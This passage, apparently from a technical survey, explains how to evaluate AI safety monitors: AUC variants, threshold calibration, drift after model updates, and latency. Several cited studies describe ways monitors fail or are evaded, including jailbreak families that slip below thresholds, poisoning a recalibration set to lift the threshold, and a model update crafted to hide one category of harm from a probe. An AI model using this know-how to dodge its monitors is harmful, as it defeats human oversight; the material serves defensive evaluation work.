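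Partial AUC depends on where the developer sets the upper limit on the FPR, and it still averages over thresholds within that range that the operator will not use. Gao tested it in an exploratory experiment with a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. Optimising the probe for partial AUC up to an FPR of 10% lowered its full AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at a threshold meant to keep the FPR below 10%, its TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. A developer who chose between the two versions by full AUC would have picked the worse one for use under that limit. However, Gao had already seen the test results when he ran this experiment, and a similar attempt for an FPR of 5% reduced the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%.

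### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (TPR) at every threshold, and AUPRC is the area under it. Researchers often calculate AUPRC as average precision. They set the threshold just low enough to flag each harmful item in turn, note the precision each time, and average the results. For the nine exchanges, the four precision values are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, which average about 0.75.

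Copying each harmless exchange ten times reduces this average to 0.38, while the AUC remains 0.75. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, gives an example with an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. AUPRC therefore provides information about false alarms that AUC does not, but its value holds only for the test set's base rate. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns that the ranking of classifiers can also change if the share of positive cases in the test set differs from that in the real problem.

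*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that AUC counts every ranking mistake equally, whereas AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. Suppose a developer corrects one of the monitor's mistakes by swapping the scores of the harmless exchange at 0.8 and the harmful one at 0.7. The AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and average precision rises to 0.83. Swapping the scores of the harmless exchange at 0.4 and the harmful one at 0.3 instead also raises the AUC to 0.80, but average precision rises only to 0.77.

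That weighting suits a monitor whose false alarms are a serious problem, since only the highest scores lead to alarms. It is less suitable where missing harm would be worse, because the harmful items a monitor misses have low scores. McDermott and colleagues reject the common claim that AUPRC is generally better when positive cases are rare. They found the claim in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it.

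They also warn that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. They simulated two groups, in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive. Repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. A monitor tuned this way might improve for users of one language while getting worse for users of another in which harmful requests are rarer.

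*Resolving power* (2023) points out that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the test set is small and positive cases are rare, as in a realistic test of a safety monitor.

### Scores from a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe"

All these curves need scores, but many guard models return only a verdict, which gives a single operating point. However, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token before it writes one, and a developer with access to these probabilities can turn them into a score.

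Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, used this method to test a guard model they had trained for the language and culture of Taiwan. The first token of the model's answer is either "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the token's probability *p* if the token is "unsafe", and 1 − *p* if it is "safe". A "safe" with a probability of 0.95 therefore gives a score of 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.55 gives 0.45. An operator who wants to catch more harm could set the threshold at 0.4, which would flag the second item even though the model's answer was "safe".

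From these scores, Chu and colleagues calculated an AUPRC of 0.970 for TWGuard, compared with 0.654 for Llama Guard 3, the model they started from. They chose AUPRC because it doesn't require picking a threshold. However, it depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test set, which was 20% of the 665 prompts they used, compared with 7.18% in the full collection.

Even 7.18% may be much higher than the share of harmful prompts in ordinary use. Of the 1,302 harmful prompts in the collection, 633 were harmless prompts that a language model turned into harmful ones, 621 came from an internet forum, and only 48 came from real conversations with an AI assistant. The two models can still be compared because both scored the same prompts, but neither AUPRC applies directly to a running service.

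### Pooled and within-task AUC

An AUC can also be high because most of the pairs behind it are easy to rank for a reason unrelated to the monitor's purpose. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in systems that predict whether an AI agent will fail at its task. Like safety monitors, these systems read the record of an agent's work and raise an alarm when its run seems to be going wrong.

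Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the easy task nine times and the hard task once. A predictor that uses no information from the run itself scores each run by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failed run is from the hard task and the successful run is from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task and have equal scores, which count as half correct. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. Its AUC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, although it can't distinguish failed runs from successful runs of the same task.

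A pooled AUC compares runs from all tasks, while a within-task AUC compares only runs of the same task. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs belong to the same task, then

pooled AUC = *w* × within-task AUC + (1 − *w*) × cross-task AUC.

In the example *w* is 18%. With thousands of tasks it becomes tiny, because each run is compared mostly with runs from other tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied 80,036 runs by three language models on 3,591 programming tasks, and grouped the runs by model and task. Only 0.025% of the pairs came from the same group.

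One scorer gave each run the failure rate of the same model's other attempts at the same task. It reached a pooled AUC of 0.9454 without reading anything the agent had done in the run. Its within-task AUC was 0.5000, because in that comparison all attempts at a task received the same score. A predictor that read the agent's first five turns had a lower pooled AUC of 0.686 but a higher within-task AUC of 0.543. Pooled AUC therefore puts the two systems in the wrong order for deciding which run to stop.

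Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful, for example when an operator is deciding where to spend computing time. The within-task AUC rose to 0.653 after twenty turns, which suggests that failing runs do leave traces and that these become clearer as the agent works. The study recommends publishing the within-task AUC and the share of same-task pairs alongside the pooled AUC.

Safety tests can have the same weakness if the harmful and harmless items differ in source or subject. Calculating the AUC separately within each subject would reveal this, but only for subjects with both harmful and harmless items, as in Checkervarty's paired replies.

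### Alarms that come too late

When the item is a whole session, AUC usually doesn't measure when the monitor noticed the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* contains about 6,200 records of agents at work, and in each harmful one it marks the period from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one record, the agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords, and it sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would come too late to prevent the theft, but it would count just as much in an ordinary AUC as an alarm at message 25.

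Monitors that judged the agent's actions had AUCs of 0.95 for attacks in which the user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, and 0.99 for attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. But for the split-up jobs, all the monitors did poorly at raising their first alarm within the marked period. An operator who wants to stop an agent in time needs this timing result as well as the AUC.

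### When AUC is the right measure

AUC is a reasonable choice when researchers compare designs before anyone knows where the monitor will run, how much harm a false alarm will do or which threshold the operator will need. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for this purpose because correcting any ranking mistake raises AUC by the same amount. For example, to find which layer of a language model contains the most information about harmful requests, a researcher can train one probe per layer and compare their AUCs. Gao similarly says that a high AUC on new data can show that a model's activations contain a useful signal, but that an operator needs further evidence before using that signal to raise alarms.

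The comparison is safest when one monitor's ROC curve lies above the other's everywhere, because that monitor has the higher TPR at every FPR and ranks first by AUC, partial AUC and AUPRC. If the curves cross, as they do for the three monitors with an AUC of 0.95, the better choice depends on the FPR the operator can accept. Publishing the whole curve, with enough detail at FPRs below 1%, lets readers check whether the curves cross and find the TPR at their own FPR limit.

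## Setting an alarm threshold and checking it on real traffic

Once an operator has decided how many false alarms are acceptable, they need a threshold that keeps the monitor within that limit. Developers usually set it with calibration data, a collection of harmless examples. The threshold keeps false alarms within the limit on similar items, but real users may write quite different prompts, and the monitored model may change later.

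### From harmless scores to a threshold

Suppose the operator accepts an FPR of 1% and the developer has 1,000 harmless prompts. The developer scores them all and sets the threshold at the score that exactly ten of them exceed (the 0.99 quantile). The monitor raises an alarm for any score above the threshold. The developer then runs the monitor on other harmless prompts without changing the threshold. The share it flags is the realised FPR, which may differ from the 1% target.

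The developer uses harmful examples only after fixing the threshold, to measure the TPR. Biswas (2026) followed this order in *Confidently Wrong* with three published detectors of prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model reads. He set each detector's threshold at the 0.99 quantile of its scores for harmless examples in a clean benchmark and kept it there when the attacks changed. Setting a new threshold for each dataset would have shown how well each detector performs with ideal tuning, which isn't possible for an operator whose traffic nobody has labelled yet.

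### How many harmless items a threshold needs

A threshold set to flag 1% of 200 harmless prompts depends on the two highest scores. If the developer drew another 200 prompts from the same source, it would depend on two different prompts. When two of 200 prompts exceed a threshold, its true FPR is usually between 0.3% and 3.6%. In the earlier example of a million exchanges a day, that means about 3,000 to 36,000 false alarms daily.

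To show that the FPR is below some limit α, the developer needs enough harmless items to make a lucky result unlikely. If the true FPR were α, the chance of seeing no alarm among *m* independent harmless items would be (1 − α)^*m*. For 95% confidence this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α).

Gao uses this formula to decide whether a developer can set a threshold at all. It also gives the number of items needed to check a threshold that someone has already frozen. If one of the items does trigger an alarm, the check needs more of them:

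| FPR to rule out | Harmless items needed with no alarm | Harmless items needed with one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

In the earlier example, the FPR had to be about 0.005% for half of the alarms to be real. Confirming an FPR that low would take about 60,000 harmless exchanges with no false alarms.

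A developer with few harmless calibration items can still keep false alarms within the limit by setting a stricter threshold. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, Gao could let 11 of 372 items score above the threshold, one of 100, or none of 69. With 69 items, a probe for high-stakes requests wrongly flagged only 1% of new harmless items, well below the 5% limit, and caught only half of the high-stakes requests. More calibration data would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections.

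With too few harmless cases, no threshold can meet the requirement. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% FPR budget. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reports the resulting FPR of zero as an abstention, because a monitor that never raises an alarm also never detects anything.

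The formula assumes independent items, so variants of one template add little evidence. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, calibrated a monitor that flags replies closely resembling documents the agent has read, because the agent may be passing on planted instructions. At the calibrated threshold, it flagged none of 192 harmless replies. If those replies were independent, this would be good evidence of an FPR below 1.6%. But they came from only 24 request templates, and if all replies to one template get the same verdict, the result rules out only an FPR above about 12%.

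On 192 harmless replies to new templates, the same procedure led to 15 false alarms (8%) for one language model and 69 (36%) for another. The small number of templates alone cannot explain the second rate. The new templates and documents also had different formats, which evidently affected the scores. The stricter threshold also reduced the number of harmful replies the monitor caught. For the first model, it caught 11 of 19 at its default threshold and one after calibration.

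### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well thresholds set on curated prompts work on prompts from real users. They studied four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal computations. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how training on a prompt would change the model. HiddenDetect looks for activations related to refusals, and the fourth is a linear probe. Their baseline was a text filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model.

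They tested all five on four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), using twelve families of published jailbreak prompts. They set the threshold once with 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and once with about 1,000 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. They then measured the realised FPR on 500 other ToxicChat prompts and 500 prompts from WildChat, another collection of real conversations. Anthropic has also used WildChat to set a threshold.

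The threshold set on Dolly for a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 5% worked on new Dolly prompts, where MTK's FPR on Llama 2 stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, however, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. An operator who planned for 50,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges would get between 116,000 and 272,000. GradSafe, the probe and the perplexity filter also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect exceeded it on three. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

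A threshold based on 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could explain a realised FPR of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. When they calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the main cause was the kind of prompt. Dolly prompts received lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the probe, this may be partly because Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless reference examples.

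Some of the apparent false alarms might have been real attacks, so the researchers removed WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak, but the result hardly changed. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts transferred to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

A large enough calibration set does not protect against this kind of mismatch. In Gao's test on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, 100 harmless cases were enough to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm budget. The probe then raised false alarms on 14 of 75 new cases, or 18.7%. If both sets of cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The formula's 95% confidence accounts for chance variation in sampling, but only for traffic that resembles the calibration data.

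### A change of task

Even among ordinary users, the right threshold may depend on what they ask the model to do. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for backdoors, harmful behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only after a secret trigger. The monitor relies on a technique that many services already use to speed up their models, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor becomes active, the large model's output departs from the draft model's predictions, and it usually rejects more tokens. The monitor raises an alarm when the share of accepted tokens is unusually low.

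On harmless prompts, the average share of the draft model's tokens that were accepted was about 0.83 for school mathematics problems and 0.68 for summaries of news articles. Mathematics has fewer plausible next words, so the draft model predicts them correctly more often. An alarm threshold just below the normal range for mathematics would flag many ordinary summaries, while a threshold suited to summaries would be needlessly lenient for mathematics.

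After the change of prompts, the monitor could still separate harmless from triggered answers within each task, though less well for summaries. Its AUC was 1.000 for mathematics, 0.979 for general chat, 0.965 for programming and 0.874 for summaries. Wen and colleagues conclude that operators do not need a new detector for each task but should set the threshold on recent traffic and update it as the traffic changes.

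### Detection at the corrected threshold

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on ToxicChat instead of Dolly, the realised FPR on new ToxicChat prompts came close to the 5% budget (3.2% to 5.4% for MTK). But most of the new thresholds were higher, so the detectors missed more attacks. The probe's average TPR across the twelve jailbreak families fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. With the Dolly thresholds, the probe had reached the higher rates while raising three to four times as many false alarms as the budget allowed.

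The losses were greater at a budget of 1%. On Llama 2, the five detectors had these averages across the jailbreak families, with thresholds set on ToxicChat:

| Detector | AUC | TPR at a 1% budget | TPR at a 5% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

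The perplexity filter's AUC is barely better than chance, but with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate (FPR), it caught more than MTK did. It detected every prompt of one family, SAA, and few of most others. Across all four models, the highest average TPR of any internal detector at this setting was 41.6%, for the probe on Llama 3. MTK had the highest average AUC, 0.962, on the same model, but caught only 17.4% at this setting. These results are less precise than they look, because the realised FPR on the 500 test prompts ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or between two and ten false alarms.

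An average over families can also hide an almost complete failure on one of them. On Llama 2, MTK ranked SAA prompts well (AUC 0.942) but caught only 11.4% of them at the 5% budget. If harmful and harmless scores followed bell curves of equal width, that AUC would give a TPR of about 72%. The SAA scores instead lay close together just below the threshold, as with the narrow-spread monitor in the earlier example. Lowering the threshold slightly would have caught every SAA prompt and raised the realised FPR from 5.4% to 7.6%.

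The 500 SAA prompts were variants of a single harmful request, so the result could have been specific to that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and MTK caught 11.2% of them. Other detectors also missed most of the prompts in some families. At the 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model caught less than 20% of some family of 50 or more prompts, despite an AUC of at least 0.85 on that family. Excluding SAA, this was still true of nine combinations, eight of which missed most of the Zulu family.

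### Detection that depends on a random draw

MTK's results also depend on a random seed, a number that determines which reference prompts and test attacks the program draws. MTK's developers published one seed for each language model. Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with about 50 seeds per model and ranked the runs by average AUC. The published seed came first for Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second for Llama 2. Seeds chosen at random would very rarely all rank this high, but the researchers draw no conclusion about how the developers chose the published ones.

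The average AUC varied little between seeds, but an unusually good seed can greatly raise the detection rate. On Mistral, MTK caught every SAA prompt with the published seed. The median detection rate over 50 seeds was only 30.3%, and the results ranged from 0% to 100%. The range was the same when the researchers kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the reference prompts.

A developer can choose reference prompts to improve detection of a family of attacks that the monitor misses, but this may reduce detection of others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with examples resembling SAA and set the threshold again. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the change reduced detection of SAA and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

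Tehabsim and colleagues point out that ToxicChat and WildChat stand in for real traffic but don't represent every service, and that software assigned WildChat's harmless labels. The attackers in the study did not adapt their prompts to the detectors, and attackers who did might succeed more often than these results suggest. The researchers made their own adaptations of GradSafe for three of the models and of HiddenDetect for all four, so the study is a poor basis for ranking the detectors. The TPR also measures the share of attack prompts flagged rather than the harm prevented. When the researchers read 40 answers that an automatic test had labelled harmful, only three contained harmful instructions that someone could act on.

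### Thresholds after a model update

Updating a model changes the activations that a probe reads. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that storing a model's numbers less precisely did little damage to existing probes, but that further training often damaged them. In most of the damaged cases, the model still contained the signal, but the old probe was no longer aligned with it. Duan measured the damage mainly by AUC, which may not change when the scores shift.

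The earlier monitor, whose scores follow bell curves of equal spread, had a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1%. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation and the threshold stays fixed, the FPR rises to about 9% and the TPR to 84%. If the update lowers every score by the same amount, the FPR falls to about 0.04% and the TPR to 16%. The AUC stays the same in both cases.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold for an FPR of 1%, and applied each probe and its threshold unchanged to the next version of the model. In 18 such comparisons, covering 16 public updates of models with up to nine billion parameters, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

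The FPR rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions replaced the basic version, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The one update that lowered the FPR, from one instruction-following version of Mistral 7B to the next, also lowered the TPR from 73.8% to 36.5%. An operator would probably notice fifteen times as many alarms, but might mistake a sudden drop in alarms for an improvement.

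The researchers then compared ways of finding such damage without labelling any new prompts. They extended nine of the comparisons to probes on many layers of each model, which gave 156 cases. In about 103 of these, the FPR had risen or fallen by at least a factor of two. One check used Duan's criteria, which raised a warning if the AUC fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70. Another scored the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and counted how many exceeded the old threshold. A third estimated that count from the mean and spread of the scores, and a fourth tested for any change in the distribution of scores.

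| Check after the update | Damaged cases found | Undamaged cases correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in AUC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Direct count at the old threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| FPR estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The direct count has the same sampling problem as the original threshold. With 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target, about ten alarms are expected, so a few more or fewer can make the FPR appear to double or halve.

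It is unclear how often updates cause this damage in practice. In the first half of the study, Shire and Kim had no fixed rule for choosing the updates, and the FPR at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second half, they set a rule in advance, and the FPR doubled or halved in only three of nine. The halves also differed in the kind of update and in how they presented prompts to the models, so the study can't show which difference explains the change in results. It gives much stronger evidence that AUC is the wrong check for a frozen threshold.

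### What recalibration repairs and what it costs

After an update, the operator can score the stored harmless prompts again and take a new quantile as the threshold. This brought the FPR back to within about 2% of its target in Shire and Kim's first nine comparisons (for example, to between 0.98% and 1.02% for a target of 1%). The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because their old scores don't apply to the new model. The prompts must also still resemble current traffic.

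A new threshold does not make the probe better at telling harmful from harmless prompts. In the Mistral case with the largest increase, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold, because of the much higher FPR, and 35.1% with the new one. Recalibration left the TPR close to or above its earlier level in the other comparisons of that group, except for the same update on a second dataset. An operator who needs to catch more harmful prompts at the same FPR has to retrain or replace the monitor.

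Attackers who can add prompts to the stored set can also exploit recalibration. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, ten scores may lie above the threshold. Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts with very high scores. These accounted for all ten scores allowed above the threshold, so the threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt. The monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

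Unlabelled live traffic causes a similar problem even without an attacker, because some of its prompts are harmful. The researchers tried a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among the scores of recent traffic. This worked when harmful prompts made up 1% of traffic both before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, they took up more of the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. In most comparisons, the TPR then fell to between 20% and 23%.

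Harmless prompts alone can't show that a monitor has stopped detecting a particular kind of harm. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the model update and uses it to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five attempts, and neither the AUC nor the estimated FPR revealed it. Testing the probe on a secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss in all three cases. But they designed this check after seeing the attack and did not test it against an attacker who expected it.

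## Measuring speed in memory and in a running service

A monitor that can block a request or an answer makes every user wait for its check. Developers usually publish this delay as a single figure in milliseconds, and the smallest figures come from in-memory benchmarks. In a running service, users also wait for the network, for other users' requests and sometimes for the model to finish writing. The delay they notice may therefore be many times longer than the published figure.

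### Timing a check in memory

In an in-memory benchmark, the test program loads the data, reads the clock, passes an item to the monitor and reads the clock again when the monitor returns its verdict. Some checks take only a few microseconds, so developers often time a batch of calls and divide the total time by the number of calls. This makes the average more precise, but it hides any single slow call in the batch.

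The first calls are usually slower because the program is still loading code and reserving memory, so developers make some warm-up calls and leave them out of the results. This is reasonable for measuring steady operation. But a service has the same slow start whenever the operator restarts it or adds a machine, and users who arrive then wait longer.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, timed AgenticRV, software that connects monitors to AI agents. The test monitors returned a verdict at once without examining anything, so the added time came from the connecting software alone. The test agent was a single step in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. One run took 223 microseconds without AgenticRV, 919 with AgenticRV but no monitor, and 1,333 with one monitor. The first monitor therefore added about 414 microseconds, and a real monitor would add its own computation time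 to that.

Ferrando ran each test in 20 fresh processes, each with three warm-up batches and five measured batches of about 200 milliseconds. It used fresh processes because calls within one process share the same memory layout and background conditions, so they may all run slightly fast or slightly slow. Ferrando averaged the results within each process, then calculated the margin of error from the differences between processes. The timings included work that a call had queued for later, but not start-up or shutdown.

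Multiplying the time one monitor adds can overestimate the time several add together, because most of the fixed overhead comes with the first. When AgenticRV checked an agent's tool calls, the first monitor added 276 microseconds, but eight monitors together added 869, far less than eight times 276.

The time also depends on what the monitor reads and decides. For an item of 256 kilobytes, passing on only the header added 134 microseconds, while computing a checksum of the whole item added 751. Blocking a tool call took 144 microseconds less than allowing it, because the blocked tool never ran. The system may therefore look faster in a test made up mostly of attacks than in ordinary use, where it allows almost everything.

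Percentage slowdowns from an in-memory benchmark are of little use for predicting how much a monitor will slow other agents. AgenticRV with one monitor added 1.1 milliseconds, which made the test agent about six times slower only because the agent did almost nothing. If an agent waits two seconds for a language model, the same delay adds less than 0.1%. Ferrando also gives this warning and lists what the benchmark leaves out: cold starts, simultaneous requests, monitors on other machines, network delays and the computation that real monitors do.

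In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) timed three monitors on a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. One monitor checks where aircraft and patient records may go, another checks the order and timing of actions, and a third searches the text for telltale words. Together, the three took an average of 5.2 microseconds per event, with a median of 4.9 microseconds. The 99th percentile (p99) was 13.3 microseconds, so only 1% of checks took longer.

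Kekatos and colleagues state that the monitors ran in the test process on a single thread, and that the times exclude the network and the language model. The figure is therefore easy to interpret as the time taken to apply the rules. The exclusions also help to explain why AgenticRV took about 80 times as long for a monitor that did nothing. Ferrando's timing included the handling of events around the monitor, whereas Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded events. The two tests also ran on different computers.

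The 65,000 measurements came from only 65 tool calls, each replayed 1,000 times. The repetition gives precise times for those 65 calls but little information about others. Calls that needed only a table lookup took about 1.4 microseconds. Calls that involved locations took longer because the monitor had to search a map for the shortest path, which takes longer on a larger map. The third monitor only compares words with a fixed list. Kekatos and colleagues suggest replacing it with a trained classifier, which would probably take far longer than all three monitors do now.

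### From separate components to a complete check

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) timed a classifier-based monitor in parts and as a whole. Reflex-Guard runs on the operator's own hardware and checks prompts before they reach the language model. It first decodes disguised text. An embedding model then turns the prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a small classifier calculates a score from them. On a Tesla T4 graphics processor, the embedding took 35.27 milliseconds per prompt. With logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the components took 37.97 milliseconds in total.

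The researchers then timed the complete check on 100 randomly chosen prompts. This time includes converting data between components, irregular delays on the graphics processor, and pauses while the program frees memory it no longer needs. They tested seven classifiers, four of which had these times in milliseconds:

| Classifier | Sum of components | Complete check, median | Complete check, mean | Complete check, p99 |
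|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 37.59 | 41.71 | 54.88 | 284.73 |
| Logistic regression | 37.97 | 40.85 | 53.17 | 325.80 |
| HistGradientBoosting | 44.67 | 53.34 | 69.81 | 463.53 |
| Random Forest | 166.94 | 181.53 | 193.97 | 422.88 |

For logistic regression, the median is 8% above the sum of the components, so the sum is a good guide to a typical check. The mean is 40% above the sum because some checks are much slower, and the p99 is more than eight times as high. Ahmed and colleagues want checks to take less than 100 milliseconds, since real-time applications usually have to respond within that time. The typical check meets this limit easily with three of the four classifiers, but the slowest checks exceed it with all four.

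The abstract of *Reflex-Guard* gives 37.6 milliseconds as the "end-to-end" latency. This matches the sum of LightGBM's component times, not any of the times for a complete check. A reader would expect an end-to-end figure to include data conversion and memory pauses. The recall quoted beside it is for HistGradientBoosting.

Even the mean times for the complete check are uncertain. In a separate comparison of speed and recall, the same paper reports means of 65.24 milliseconds for LightGBM and 52.87 for HistGradientBoosting, which reverses their order in the table above. A few slow checks can easily cause such a difference. If five of 100 prompts take 300 milliseconds instead of 41, the mean rises by about 13 milliseconds. With so few prompts, medians are safer for ranking classifiers of similar speed.

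### Slow checks and percentiles

Whether an operator needs the mean or a percentile depends on how the checks combine. If an agent's actions go through 50 checks one after another, the expected total delay is 50 times the mean, or about 2.7 seconds with the logistic regression times above. Multiplying the median by 50 would give 2.0 seconds, because the median doesn't reflect how slow the slowest checks are.

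Percentiles describe single long waits, which users notice more than a small regular delay. Long waits become common when one task needs many checks. If each of *n* independent checks has a 1% chance of taking longer than the p99, then

chance of at least one such check = 1 − 0.99^*n*.

For 50 checks this is 39%, so a delay that affects one check in a hundred would affect about two tasks in five. The formula also applies when several monitors check the same item at the same time and the system waits for the slowest. With eight monitors, about 8% of items would wait for a check that exceeds its monitor's p99.

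In practice, slow checks are rarely independent. They tend to cluster when the machine is busy or the program is freeing memory, so fewer than 39% of tasks would contain a slow check, but some of those tasks would contain several. A developer can measure this by timing whole tasks as well as single checks.

Estimating a p99, like setting a threshold for a 1% FPR, requires many measurements because both depend on the highest 1% of values. With 100 independent measurements, there is a 37% chance that none exceeds the true p99. Reflex-Guard's p99 of 325.80 milliseconds therefore depends on one or two prompts and could be far from the true value. With 10,000 measurements, about 100 would exceed the true p99, and the estimate would be much more stable.

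### Networks, queues and other users

If the monitor and the model run on different machines, sending the text and returning the verdict adds delay. If the hypothetical monitor described earlier needs 0.4 milliseconds per check and a message takes one millisecond each way, the total delay is 2.4 milliseconds, six times the advertised figure. The difference is larger if the monitor belongs to an outside provider. Ahmed and colleagues put the network delay of commercial moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds.

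*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the transport company Uber that checks each user's request before an AI agent acts on it, and checks the agent's answer before the user receives it. The team wanted at least 90% of calls to the monitor to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet this limit consistently because of network and server delays, so the team chose a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters that it could run on its own servers. The model writes a single token, which means either "allow" or "block".

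A server also has to handle several users at once. If a test program sends each request only after the previous answer has arrived, it never creates a queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, requests arrive at random, the server handles one at a time and the computing time varies randomly. The average delay, including the wait, is then

average delay = *s* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average computing time and *u* the share of time the server is busy. A check that takes 20 milliseconds of computing has an average delay of 40 milliseconds when the server is busy half the time, 100 at 80% and 400 at 95%. Language-model servers process several requests together, so the formula doesn't predict their delays exactly. But they also slow down sharply as they approach full capacity.

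Pal and colleagues measured the effect of load by sending 5 to 50 requests a second to one accelerator, a processor built for AI models. The median call took between 19.43 and 25.34 milliseconds, and 90% of calls took no more than about 61 milliseconds at any load. The p99 rose from 76.77 to 104.15 milliseconds, passing 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. The monitor met its target at every load they tested, but at a steady 30 requests a second, the slowest 1% of calls would amount to about 26,000 a day.

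The hypothetical service handles a million exchanges a day, or about 11.6 a second on average. If the monitor checks both the request and the answer, it handles about 23 calls a second. Traffic at busy hours could be several times higher, so the operator would need measurements at peak load or a second accelerator.

These times cover only the call to the model, not the application or the network. They are also shorter because about 93% of each input is the same instructions and policy text, and the server stores and reuses the computation for that part. A service whose instructions change with every request could not save time this way.

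The same model has a median of 95 milliseconds elsewhere in the paper, in the comparison that led the team to choose it. Pal and colleagues attribute a reduction of about 30% to their new server software, which would bring 95 milliseconds down only to about 67. Other differences between the two measurements must account for the rest. Readers can tell little about a model's speed from its name without a description of the hardware, the software and the load.

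### Monitoring before and during the answer

Users of a chat service usually see the answer appear bit by bit, so they notice both the time to first token, which is the wait before any text appears, and the speed at which the rest follows. A monitor can affect one much more than the other.

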